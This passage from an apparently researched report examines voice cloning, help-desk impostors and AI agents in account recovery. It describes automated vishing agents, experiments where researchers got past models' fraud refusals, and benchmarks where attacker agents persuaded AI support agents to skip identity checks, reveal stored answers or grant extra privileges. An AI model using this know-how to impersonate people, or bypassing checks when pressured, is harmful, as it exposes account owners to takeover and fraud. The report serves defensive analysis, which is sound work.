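The flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a caller's voice is cloned from 0.1 to about 4.5 per cent, which is a good reason to ask for another proof of identity before changing anything on the account. Passing flagged calls to a human listener adds little. If a listener as accurate as those in Barrington and colleagues' study also thinks the voice is fake, the chance rises to about 8 per cent, assuming that the listener and the software make unrelated mistakes.

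The next table repeats the calculation with Delgado and colleagues' detection rates, and with a much larger share of clones.

| Detector and share of clones | Clones flagged | Genuine callers flagged | Genuine share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector, 0.1% clones | 950 | 19,980 | 95.5% |
| Microsoft test, direct feed, 0.1% clones | 882 | 9,990 | 91.9% |
| Microsoft test, loudspeaker, 0.1% clones | 763 | 9,990 | 92.9% |
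| Example detector, 5% clones | 47,500 | 19,000 | 28.6% |

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) bases the competition's scoring rules on a 5 per cent rate of fakes and treats a missed fake as ten times as serious as a false flag. The false flag rate therefore gets a weight of (1 ÷ 10) × (95 ÷ 5), or 1.9, against a weight of 1 for the rate of missed fakes. If only 0.1 per cent of calls used clones, the same formula would give a weight of 99.9. The best system under the competition's rules could therefore be a poor choice for a bank's main phone line, where false flags matter far more.

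Cloned voices are probably more common in account recovery requests than in ordinary calls, so flagging a recovery request as synthetic speech deserves more weight. But a false flag may also cause an owner to lose the account.

False flags also affect the same people repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 of the million calls come from owners who use synthetic assistive voices. A detector that recognises 95 per cent of synthetic speech would flag about 950 of them, as many as the clones it catches. A better detector would flag even more of these owners. If the bank refuses every flagged caller, it will refuse these owners nearly every time they call.

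### Asking the caller to do something unusual

A live challenge requires the caller to do something an attacker could not have prepared, such as repeating a strange phrase, humming or coughing. A strange phrase does little to stop a voice clone, which can produce any words.

Unusual sounds, such as a cough or hum, may be harder to fake, because cloning software trained mostly on people reading aloud might produce them unconvincingly. Spoof detection research offers little evidence on this, because ASVspoof 5 also consists of people reading aloud. An attacker who uses voice conversion can also make the requested sound themselves and have the software convert it.

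Honest callers may also fail a challenge to hum or cough. Xue and colleagues found that calling apps preserve the content of speech better than its fine acoustic detail. The apps' noise suppression might also remove the hum or cough. Someone with a speech impairment may be unable to make the sound, and an account owner borrowing a phone on a train may not want to. An impostor who uses no AI can pass by simply humming. The challenge may help identify callers who need a closer look, but passing it shows only that a live person is probably on the line.

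### Altering recordings to prevent cloning

People can also try to stop attackers from making a good clone. Protective software adds a small signal to a recording before its owner posts it online. The signal is small enough that people still recognise the speaker, but it is designed to make a cloning system extract the wrong features and produce a different-sounding voice.

Fan and colleagues tested whether this protection still works when an attacker cleans the recording before cloning the voice. They used 25 speakers, six cloning systems and three protection methods. Every clone tested had passed at least one of two speaker verification systems when made from an unprotected recording. The table shows how many passed each system when made from protected recordings, before and after cleaning with the researchers' own method.

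| Protection method | Passed after protection | Passed after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% and 16% | 66% and 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% and 11% | 75% and 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% and 4% | 72% and 83% |

Protection worked well against an attacker who took no countermeasures, but cleaning the protected recordings restored most of the clones. An older cleaning tool, not designed for this purpose, also brought the clones' average pass rate on one verification system to about 60 per cent. In a listening test with 20 people, clones from cleaned recordings sounded more like the original speakers than clones from protected recordings. When the researchers redesigned one protection method with full knowledge of their cleaning method, more than 80 per cent of the clones still passed one of the verification systems.

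Newer protection may be harder to remove. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *CLEARMASK* that their method withstood attackers who tried to recover the original speech. The method filters out selected frequencies and alters the texture and echo of a recording instead of adding noise. Fan and colleagues did not test it, so the two results don't conflict.

Any such method protects only the recordings it has processed. An owner can't change videos that other people have already copied, or control a recording that someone else makes of a phone call. An attacker with enough unprotected speech from one of these sources can ignore the protected recordings.

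## AI agents that call human staff

A help-desk employee has usually never heard the account owner speak, so an impostor doesn't need to imitate the owner's voice. Public accounts of the two best-documented cases below give no sign that the callers used AI, but the cases are relevant because an AI caller would face the same staff and the same checks.

| Incident | What the attackers got | Where the account comes from | Evidence of AI |
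|---|---|---|---|
| Clorox, 2023 | Staff passwords and two-factor resets | Clorox's lawsuit, which its contractor disputes | None reported |
| Marks and Spencer, 2025 | Entry to company systems | The chairman's evidence to British MPs | None mentioned |
| US investment firms, 2026 | Unclear | Unnamed people and one firm's statement | Voice mimicry alleged |
| Fideuram, 2026 | €95 million in transfers | Two unnamed people | Cloned voice alleged |

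None of these accounts describes an AI system that held the conversation by itself.

### People who talked their way past the checks

Company help desks reset passwords and login devices for staff, so they are a way to recover accounts. The contractor Cognizant had run the help desk for Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, for more than a decade. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant in a California court over a 2023 attack. Clorox says the attack began with a phone call on 11 August 2023, according to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*.

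The caller posed as an employee and asked for a new password. The responder told the caller to connect to the company network first, but the caller claimed to have no password for that either, so the responder reset both passwords. In three calls that day, staff also reset the employee's two-factor authentication more than once and changed the phone number that received texted codes. The attackers used this account to find a second employee, who worked in IT security, and got into that employee's account with two more calls. Clorox alleges that nobody verified the first employee's identity in any of the calls.

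From January 2023, Clorox required staff to send callers through a verification tool or, if the tool was unavailable, ask for the account's username and the name of the caller's manager. This fallback was weak because outsiders can often find out who an employee's manager is. Staff also had to email the employee and the manager after a reset, but Clorox alleges that they didn't. The email to the manager might have exposed the fraud even if the caller had answered both questions correctly.

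Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that Clorox's filing includes three partial call transcripts. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the $380 million suit continue. The ruling did not decide whose account is right.

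The public record of the attack on Marks and Spencer, a British retailer, is thinner. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the company's chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that attackers got in on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation". They presented themselves as a particular person, with that person's details, rather than just asking for a new password, and a third party was also involved in the entry. Norman didn't mention AI or a help desk, or say that anyone made a phone call. His evidence is consistent with an attacker who had leaked personal data, but it doesn't establish that the attackers used account recovery.

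Attackers have used the help-desk method against other companies too. Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* describes a campaign in which callers posed as employees, got the employees' passwords reset, and kept access by registering their own device for two-factor authentication.

Staff may skip checks partly because of how companies judge their work. In *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, McWalters (2026) of Google's cloud business criticises help desks that measure employees by average call length. Asking an extra question lengthens the call and makes the employee look slower.

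### Where victims and reporters suspect AI

A cloned voice helps an attacker when the responder knows the person being impersonated. McWalters writes that attackers clone executives' voices from public recordings, such as speeches and earnings calls, and use them on help-desk calls. He attributes this to Google's threat researchers and the company's work with clients, but describes no specific case and gives no count. He also reports that voice phishing (deceiving someone by phone or voice message) accounted for 23 per cent of cloud-related security incidents in a 2026 Google review. That figure includes both cloned and ordinary voices, without separating them. As with SIM swaps, the FBI's count of AI-related complaints doesn't help here, because the account owner doesn't hear the call to the help desk.

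#### The investment firms

In August 2026 attackers phoned employees at several large US investment firms. Claims Journal's *Major Hedge Funds Targeted in Wave of Attempted Cyberattacks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, names Point72, Millennium, Two Sigma and Citadel among the targets. Point72 told investors it had been attacked but had seen no early sign of stolen client information. Two Sigma said it had stopped an attempt on its data.

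Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the attacks featured voice phishing, which the article defines as using technology to mimic voices. Voice phishing, or vishing, doesn't have to involve mimicry, and Two Sigma's statement mentions only an attempted "vishing campaign". The people may have described only phone calls, with the mimicry added by the article's definition. *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks* (Cohen, 2026) presents the use of AI as a fact. A follow-up, *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier* (Randall, 2026), relies largely on a company that sells voice security. On this evidence, the use of AI is alleged, and it is unclear whether the callers asked for account recovery.

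#### Fideuram

The Fideuram case was payment fraud by impersonation and didn't involve a request to restore access to an account. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the then chairman of Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private banking arm, received a WhatsApp message in February 2026 that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm then confirmed the instruction, and the chairman told his finance department to make the transfers.

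Two unnamed people told Reuters that the callers had copied the lawyer's voice with AI. Fideuram and Intesa declined to comment. The authorities recovered roughly €53 million of the €95 million sent. The sources put the missing amount at about €36 million, which leaves about €6 million unexplained.

If the sources are right, the case shows that a cloned voice can help persuade an experienced banker to move a very large sum. Confirmation from a second person failed as a check because the attackers supplied both the request and the confirmation. Account recovery has the same weakness when a help desk accepts a manager's word by phone. The case provides no evidence about speaker verification software or help-desk procedures. It also provides none about voice agents, because a person using voice conversion could have made the call.

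In a similar fraud in 2025, scammers imitated an Italian minister's voice. Reuters reports that the businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million abroad and later got it back.

### How a voice agent holds a phone call

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a calling agent from commercially available services. Its main parts are the same as those of many customer-service agents:

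1. A telephone link places the call and carries sound in both directions.
2. Speech recognition turns the other person's words into text.
3. A language model reads the conversation so far and writes a reply.
4. Speech synthesis reads the reply aloud, in either a stock voice or a clone.

Another program passes data between these parts, and the cycle repeats until someone hangs up. Some newer models take in and produce sound directly, without separate steps for speech recognition and synthesis. An agent with software tools can also use a website during the call.

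Each step in the agent's response adds delay. Suppose the agent waits 0.6 seconds to make sure the employee has finished speaking. It then needs 0.2 seconds to complete the transcript, 0.5 to begin a reply and 0.3 to start saying it. The employee hears 1.6 seconds of silence after every remark. Figueiredo and colleagues reduced the delay by having the agent start speaking while the language model was still generating the reply. They also had to use a less realistic voice, because more realistic speech takes longer to produce.

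If the agent replies too soon after a pause begins, it interrupts an employee who has only stopped to read a screen, but waiting longer delays every reply. When the employee interrupts, the agent has to stop talking and take into account how much of its reply the employee heard.

Long silences may make an employee suspicious, but they are weak evidence of an AI caller. They can also come from a bad connection or from an account owner who types into a device that speaks for her.

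Speech recognition errors can matter more in account recovery than in ordinary conversation, because the caller may have to write down a temporary password exactly. An agent that mishears one letter can't log in, but it can ask the employee to repeat the password, as an honest customer would.

Longer hold queues discourage human impostors more than AI agents. An agent has to get through recorded menus and recognise when a person has replaced the hold music, but it can wait on many lines at once, while a human impostor is tied up by a single call. Longer queues also make honest account owners wait.

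The number of staff still limits how many calls an attacker can make. Ten employees who spend ten minutes on each call can handle 60 calls an hour. A hundred automated calls would keep them busy for an hour and 40 minutes, and somebody would probably notice. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the calls over several weeks or many organisations.

### Two experiments from 2024

Two research teams tested automated calls in 2024. In both experiments, the agent called the person who held the secret rather than an organisation that could reset it, so neither measured account recovery directly.

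#### Persuading people to disclose information

Figueiredo and colleagues recruited 240 people online to play employees of a fictitious company. An AI agent phoned the participants and tried to obtain the sensitive and non-sensitive information they had access to. It used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and stock synthetic voices, so it didn't imitate anyone the participants knew. The researchers divided the participants into four groups and gave each group a more explicit warning than the last.

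The agent got sensitive information from 52 per cent of participants overall, including 77 per cent of those given no warning and 33 per cent of those given the strongest warning. About 68 per cent found the conversation realistic, but only 46 per cent found the caller mostly or highly credible.

Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how much the participants knew about the risk. If the lowest figure is for the unwarned group and the highest is for the group with the strongest warning, each call cost about 38 cents in both groups (0.50 × 0.77 and 1.16 × 0.33). The warnings raised the cost of each success because more calls failed.

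These success rates may not apply to real staff, and the researchers warn against extending the results directly to the real world. Participants had no job or money to protect, and the secrets were invented. But real employees may be tired or under pressure to finish calls quickly, and training doesn't guarantee that they will follow the rules, as the Clorox allegations illustrate.

#### Completing the steps of a scam

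*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether an agent could carry out the actions a scam requires while talking to someone. A researcher played a trusting victim. The agent, based on GPT-4o, had to get information from the victim and use it on real websites. The researchers ran each task five times and checked whether the agent had logged in or moved the money.

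| Task | Successes in five runs | Length of a successful call | Cost of a successful call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to Gmail | 3 | 112 seconds | $0.28 |
| Log in to Instagram | 2 | 77 seconds | $0.19 |
| Transfer cryptocurrency | 2 | 122 seconds | $0.12 |
| Obtain a gift card as a false tax official | 1 | 86 seconds | $0.17 |
| Transfer money from a bank account | 1 | 183 seconds | $2.51 |

The agent succeeded in nine of 25 runs, or 36 per cent. With so few runs, the results for single tasks are very uncertain. One success in five is consistent with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 70 per cent. The bank transfer took 26 actions, during which the agent recovered from several errors. For many of the tasks, most failures came from mishearing details such as a username or password.

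The costs cover only successful runs. If failed runs cost the same as successful ones, all 25 cost about $16.35, or about $1.80 per success. A successful bank transfer would cost about $12.55, since the attacker also pays for four failures. Both amounts are still small compared with what a bank account may hold.

Fang and colleagues deliberately left out persuasion. Figueiredo and colleagues tested it, but their agent only had to collect information. The 2024 evidence therefore covers the two halves of an automated attack separately. Multiplying the two success rates would be misleading because the tasks and participants differed so much.

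#### What has changed since

Both experiments used models that are now outdated. Fang and colleagues expected later agents to perform at least as well, and newer models do handle long series of actions much better. Both teams got around the models' built-in refusals to help with fraud with little difficulty, but this doesn't show how well refusals work in current commercial products.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, ScamAgent, which can remember a conversation over many turns and break a harmful goal into smaller ones. The paper notes that research on such agents mostly measures success, cost and the evasion of safeguards, and doesn't show how people judge whether the voice is real.

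In one experiment, 22 listeners classified 16 recorded clips, each 10 to 15 seconds long, as human or synthetic. Half were human recordings, and half were stock synthetic voices reading the same scam scripts. The listeners classified only 37.5 per cent correctly, which is worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for synthetic.

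The result probably exaggerates how badly people distinguish synthetic voices from human ones. The clips came from only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, all reading scripted hesitations such as "um", which may have made the humans sound less natural than they would when speaking freely. Barrington and colleagues' much larger study, which used cloned voices, found that listeners did somewhat better than chance. Still, many listeners in the smaller study treated pauses and filler words as signs of a human, and synthetic speech can easily include both.

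No published experiment appears to have tested an AI caller on real help-desk staff, so any estimate of how often a voice agent would succeed in account recovery is a guess. The Princeton study of phone carriers suggests how researchers could run such a test safely, because the team tried to take over only accounts it owned.

### The cost of each success

If an attacker pays for every attempt, the average cost of a success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. The comparison below assumes that a human impostor spends half an hour on each call, at $20 an hour, and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. It assumes that a voice agent costs 40 cents a call, close to the cost in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment, and succeeds 3 per cent of the time. Both success rates are invented.

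| | Human impostor | Voice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one call | $10 | $0.40 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 3% |
| Cost per success | $100 | $13 |
| Cost per success if stolen data costs $5 per target | $150 | $180 |

The agent is much less persuasive than the human in this example, but each of its successes costs about an eighth as much. Its calls are 25 times cheaper, so it would match the human's cost per success even if only 0.4 per cent of them succeeded.

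Automation reduces only the cost of the call. If the attacker must also buy $5 of personal data for every target, the agent costs more than a human caller because it needs more targets per success. The same applies to any other cost that rises with the number of attempts, such as replacing phone numbers that carriers have blocked. A check that forces the attacker to spend money on each target can remove much of the advantage of automation, even if it doesn't detect AI.

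The comparison also leaves out the risk of arrest and the value of the account. A human impostor may be the better choice against a single rich victim, because a failed call could alert them. Cheap calls matter most when the attacker has many possible targets and doesn't mind which account they get into. Vinod Paul, whose company provides cybersecurity to hedge funds, told Bloomberg that attackers who could once target 50 organisations can now target 1,000. He offered these figures as an illustration, without data.

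### Repeated calls

Suppose each of n calls succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of success per call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Norman told MPs that an attacker "has only to be lucky once" among the 50,000 people who work on Marks and Spencer's systems. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of being deceived, an attacker who tried them all would have a 99.3 per cent chance of deceiving at least one.

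Human impostors can also make repeated calls, but 100 calls take them 50 hours and cost $1,000, at $10 each. An AI agent can make the same number of calls for $40, at 40 cents each.

#### When one call affects the next

The formula can greatly overstate the danger to a particular organisation, because some organisations may never give in. Suppose half of all help desks use software that blocks a reset until the caller passes the required check, and the rest grant 6 per cent of fraudulent requests. The average is 3 per cent, for which the formula gives a 95 per cent chance of success over 100 calls. But an attacker who makes all 100 calls to one randomly chosen help desk would succeed only about 50 per cent of the time, because no number of persuasive calls will get past the software.

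Differences between employees at the same help desk have almost the opposite effect. Suppose one employee in ten is lenient and grants 30 per cent of fraudulent requests, while the others grant none, so the average is again 3 per cent. If each call reaches an employee at random, the attacker can keep calling to reach lenient employees, and has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 calls. A help desk that relies on each employee's judgement is therefore more vulnerable to repeated calls than one whose software applies the rule to everybody.

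Attackers can also learn from failed calls. A refused caller may find out which question comes next and prepare an answer, as in the three chats about the Lebara customer's account. The chance of success then rises with each call, so the formula understates the danger. An automated caller can keep an exact record of every conversation and use it in later calls to other organisations with similar procedures.

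Defenders can lower an attack's chance of success in the same way if they share what they learn. If an attacker tries each account only once, the help desk has to look for similarities between calls about different accounts, such as the same wording or synthetic voice. Organisations can also warn each other. Claims Journal reports that in March 2026 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US securities firms, opened a portal where its members share information about fraud. If the first firm an attacker calls warns the next firm in time, the warning can help that firm refuse the attacker's request.

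## AI agents that answer recovery requests

A human help desk can take only as many fraudulent calls as its staff can answer, but an organisation can run many copies of an AI responder at once. In spring 2026, outsiders used an AI-assisted recovery tool to get into thousands of Instagram accounts. That year, two research teams also published tests of how often simulated AI responders let impostors through. Much of the risk depends on which decisions the organisation leaves to the AI model and which it gives to ordinary software.

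### From a request to a tool call

Suppose the woman who left her phone on the train opens her bank's website on a laptop and asks the site's chat assistant to let her back into her account.

1. The bank's software sends a language model the bank's written instructions, a list of tools the model can use, and her message.
2. The model writes a reply that asks for her phone number and the answer to a knowledge question.
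3. She answers. The model then writes a tool call, a line of text that names a tool and fills in its details, here her number and her answer.
4. Ordinary software reads this line, looks up her record, compares the answers and returns a result such as "match" or "no match".
5. The software adds the result to the conversation. The model then writes another tool call, perhaps to send a password reset link, or a message that turns her away.

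A voice agent works the same way, with speech instead of typed messages.

The model only produces text. A user's account changes when the software carries out a tool call, so the software can always block the change at that last step.

### Instructed checks and enforced checks

The bank can require proof of identity in two ways. With an instructed check, the bank tells the model to verify every customer before resetting a password, but the reset tool works on any account, verified or not. If a caller persuades the model to skip verification, the reset goes through. With an enforced check, the reset tool works only after the verification tool has recorded a match for the same account. A caller may still persuade the model to attempt a reset without verification, but the software returns an error.

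*Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) describes a simulated bank agent that combines software checks with instructions to the model. Its verification tool returns a session token, a temporary code that the tools for balances and transfers require. As long as the software checks the token, a caller can't reach those tools just by persuading the model. The software also counts failed verification attempts, but it relies on the model to end the call after two, so a model that doesn't follow its instructions could allow a third.

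Suppose an impostor gets the model to skip the check with probability s, and otherwise passes it with probability g. The false accept rate is then s + (1 − s)g. If g is 1 per cent and s is 5 per cent, the agent admits 5.95 per cent of impostors. A check ten times as hard for impostors to pass would lower that only to 5.1 per cent. Preventing the model from skipping the original check would lower it to 1 per cent.

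Human staff can also skip a check they were told to make, as they did in nine of the Princeton SIM swaps, but a caller who gets past one employee may fail with the next. Copies of one model with the same instructions and tools tend to behave alike, so an attacker who finds a gap can use it on one account after another. The organisation can also close the gap for every copy at once.

### The Instagram case

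Meta had a reason to automate recovery, since regaining a locked Instagram account could take weeks, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports a relative increase of more than 30 per cent that year in the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada, which the company credits partly to AI. A relative increase of 30 per cent would raise a success rate of 40 per cent, for example, to 52 per cent. The figure measures how often owners get back in but doesn't count impostors, so a tool that accepted everyone would score very well.

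In March 2026, Meta announced that it was rolling out an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2026). According to Meta's product page *Customer support*, the assistant can reset passwords and "take action for you directly".

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, gives the most detailed account of a failure in High Touch Support, Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool for Instagram. A user who could not log in could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address the user gave differed from the one on file, but it didn't check this properly and sent links to addresses that had never belonged to the account.

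Opening an emailed link is normally evidence of account ownership because the owner registered the address beforehand. If the requester supplies the address during the conversation, opening the link proves only that they can read email sent to that address.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 April | Date of the breach in Meta's filing with the state of Maine |
| 31 May | Meta discovers the flaw, and instructions for using it spread on the messaging app Telegram |
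| 1 June | Press reports appear, and Meta says it has fixed the problem |
| 2 June | More users report losing their accounts |
| 5 June | Meta writes to the attorney general of Nebraska |
| 19 June | Date of notice to users in the Maine filing |

The flaw, which took no technical skill to exploit, was therefore open to attackers for about 44 days before Meta found it. The attackers typed their requests rather than cloning a voice, so speaker verification and spoof detection could not have stopped them. Krebs on Security reports that the attackers' video appeared to show them connecting from near the owner's home town. If so, a location check alone would probably have let them through.

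#### How many accounts

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give a total of 20,225 people affected, which is an upper bound. In the Nebraska letter, Meta counted users who had not turned on two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Meta warned that the owners themselves might have made some of those logins, so Nebraska could have fewer victims than the 37 Meta counted. The Decoder reports that Meta gives the same warning about the total.

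Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, report a larger number from internal Meta documents, which list about 34,000 affected accounts, 20,000 of them breached. The other 14,000 may include accounts where an attacker reset the password but couldn't log in, though Isaac and Tan don't explain the gap. The attackers changed the username on more than 3,500 accounts. Short usernames sell for high prices, so attackers had a reason to want particular accounts even if the owner had no money to steal.

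Some of the best-known examples may not have involved this flaw. Press reports listed the dormant Obama White House account among the victims. Meta confirmed that the account had been hacked but disputed that the hackers had used this flaw, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

#### What two-factor authentication did

The tool gave attackers a new password. Meta wrote that this password let an attacker log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. If the owner had enabled it, the attacker also needed a code or device that the tool didn't replace.

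Meta's version is more believable than the opposite claim in Quartz (2026), that the flaw let attackers bypass two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reports that the attackers who released the video said their method had failed on every protected account. They had no obvious reason to understate what it could do.

The protection would have failed if the tool had also reset the second proof, as Clorox alleges its contractor did for an impostor.

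#### The repairs

Meta told Nebraska that on the day it identified the attacks, it turned off the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled all outstanding reset links the code had generated. It then required everyone whose account might be affected to authenticate again before using it, and told users to reset their passwords. It promised to add a proper comparison with the address on file before switching the tool back on. It was also reviewing similar recovery procedures on its other platforms.

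It is unclear whether Meta's first repair worked immediately. The day after Meta declared the problem solved, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram groups claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web. Android Authority reports that some developers claimed Meta had removed only the button that opened the tool, leaving the system behind it reachable. No published report confirms this claim. Some users who reported losses after the repair may have lost their accounts earlier and only found out when Meta locked the accounts or emailed them.

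Meta continued to use AI for support. According to the internal documents that Isaac and Tan describe, it paused one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, and left its other products running. This fits the letter if that experiment was the faulty tool, but the published accounts don't establish whether it was.

### A persuaded chatbot or a missing comparison

Most news reports describe attackers who talked an AI into helping them. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, published by this week in security, describes a chatbot that hackers "repeatedly tricked". Inside Retail cites cybersecurity experts who told Reuters that attackers had persuaded the chatbot to reset login details without checking identity. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI chatbots are as open to persuasion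 as human support staff.

Meta rejects this explanation. It told Nebraska that the tool had worked as intended and that a bug in "a separate code path" had left the address unchecked. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that internal checks had failed but "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

The published accounts show no sign that the model resisted, so they don't support the idea that attackers persuaded it. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a short, plain request to link a new email address. Willison (2026), a software developer, commented that this hardly counted as an attack on the model. The evidence better fits Meta's version, in which the model passed on an ordinary request and the software carried it out without making the comparison. Meta also gave this version to a state law-enforcement officer, which gave the company a reason to be careful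 with the facts, but outsiders can't verify it without the code and the conversation records.

The two versions call for different fixes. If attackers had persuaded the model, Meta could train it to refuse more doubtful requests, or take the decision away from it. If the software failed to compare two addresses, that training would help only if the model had access to the registered address and could detect that the new one was different.

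Meta's explanation still leaves the design open to criticism. The tool accepted an address from the conversation, so the account's security depended on one comparison. A safer tool would accept only the account name, and the software would send the link to the address already on file, so neither the model nor the person typing could redirect it. Owners who have lost access to their old mailbox would then need another way to recover their accounts. Willison concluded that a support bot should not be able to complete an account takeover in one step.

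Human support agents can't always be relied on to verify a requester's identity, as the Princeton calls show, although The Next Web argues that one would have done so here. But automation made it easy to repeat the attack thousands of times. It also made errors harder to correct, since users who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they couldn't reach a person.

### What the agent can read

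Attackers can exploit a check that an AI agent has been instructed to make, even when the software has no bugs. Li and colleagues measured how often this happened in simulated bank call centres, company IT desks and delivery companies. They built voice agents on seven AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2 Audio. An attacking agent, also based on GPT-4o, held conversations of up to ten exchanges with each voice agent. GPT-4o then judged from a transcript whether the attack had succeeded.

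Each agent was tested with two kinds of access to customer data. In the direct version, the agent could read the raw records, including the details used to verify a caller. In the query-only version, it could send questions to another layer of software, which returned limited results. The table shows the lowest and highest attack success rates among the seven models.

| What the attacker wanted | Direct access | Query-only access |
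|---|---|---|
| To get past the identity check | 9.2% to 18.0% | 0% |
| To obtain private information | 13.6% to 27.8% | 0% |
| To get more powers than the account allowed | 6.4% to 27.8% | 3.2% to 14.8% |
| To plant false information | 3.6% to 18.8% | 7.2% to 15.2% |

An agent with direct access to the stored answer can see it while talking to the caller who is supposed to supply it. The agent may reveal the answer, accept one that is close but wrong, or skip the check and provide the service the caller wants. US Mobile's staff similarly gave away answers shown on their screens. With query-only access, software can compare the caller's answer with the stored one without showing the stored answer to the model.

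#### How much the zero proves

The paper's text gives 20.8 per cent as the highest rate for getting past the identity check, but the highest in its main results is 18.0 per cent. The 20.8 per cent figure matches a separate run in which another model, Grok 4.1, played the attacker.

The number of trials is also unclear. Li and colleagues describe ten attempts for each of five attacker personalities, which makes 50 trials per model for each type of attack. But with 50 trials, every rate must be a multiple of 2 per cent, and the rate for GPT-4o was 10.4 per cent. All seven rates for the identity check fit 250 trials, the number the paper gives for all five types of attack together.

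This affects how much reassurance the zeros offer. An upper bound for the true success rate p is the value at which n independent attempts would all fail 5 per cent of the time, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

- With 50 trials, p could be as high as 5.8 per cent.
- With 250 trials, p could be as high as 1.2 per cent.

Even if each call had only a 1.2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 independent calls would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A bank can be more confident than the bound alone justifies if it can show that its software blocks every tool until the check succeeds. It would have to show this by examining the software, because no number of test calls would be enough.

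The finding of zero bypasses also applies only to attackers who did not have the answers. The simulated bank verified customers by phone number and a personal question, such as a pet's name or city of birth. In the tests of the identity check, the researchers did not give the attacking agent those details. Query-only access keeps the bank's agent from revealing the answer, but a caller with leaked personal data could still pass in both versions. The scoring rules would not count this as a bypass because the caller had authenticated.

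#### What a verified caller can still obtain

Query-only access did not prevent privilege escalation, in which attackers get more than they are entitled to. In these tests, the attacking agent had valid login details and then asked for something they did not entitle it to, such as a higher credit limit. The success rate was 14.8 per cent for the most vulnerable model. The simulated tool for raising credit limits could approve requests automatically in test mode, so the model may have been the only obstacle.

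A bank may require more proof to change the registered phone than to block a card. Software that records only that the caller "passed" cannot enforce this difference. It has to record what the caller proved, and each tool has to check for the proof its action requires.

The simulated agents were probably easier to exploit because they were instructed never to refuse to help and never to send customers to a branch or website for basic requests. A bank that gives its agents similar instructions to reduce waiting times may also make them easier to exploit. Agents allowed to hand difficult cases to an employee might have done better, but the study did not make that comparison.

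#### Human callers did better

Li and colleagues also had three people attack the agents with direct access. They got past the identity check in 13.6 to 22.0 per cent of attempts, depending on the model, and did better than the synthetic caller against all seven models, by three to five percentage points. On the other types of attack, neither was consistently better. Three people are too few to represent human impostors, and the synthetic caller used an older model, so the result doesn't show that people would still have the advantage now.

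The synthetic caller's voice made little difference. For any one model, the identity check rates with male and female voices differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. The attacker's personality, such as impatient, friendly or confused, also had little effect on average. The access design had a far larger effect than either.

All seven tested models have since been superseded, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would give in to a caller. Keeping secret answers away from the model is likely to remain useful for longer, because a model can't reveal something it never received.

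### When a customer can argue with the agent

A support agent can receive a recovery request as a written ticket or in a live conversation. In *DUMA-Bench*, Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026) tested text-based agents in both settings. They ran 14 models through simulated office and support tasks, first without an active user and then with a customer or colleague, always played by GPT-4o-mini, who could reply and apply pressure. Across the benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 26.9 per cent without an active user to 41.1 per cent with one.

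In the group of tasks on identity spoofing (pretending to be someone else), the rate rose from 4.0 to 16.9 per cent. In one task, an important customer urgently wants a refund without verification. In another, the requester claims that a manager has approved a change of email address. The remaining task is a control, in which a genuine customer completes verification and asks for a refund.

The scoring for these tasks is more reliable than a model's opinion of a transcript because software checks the simulated account afterwards, for example for a refund with no record of verification. An agent that breaks the rules fails even if it promised to follow them.

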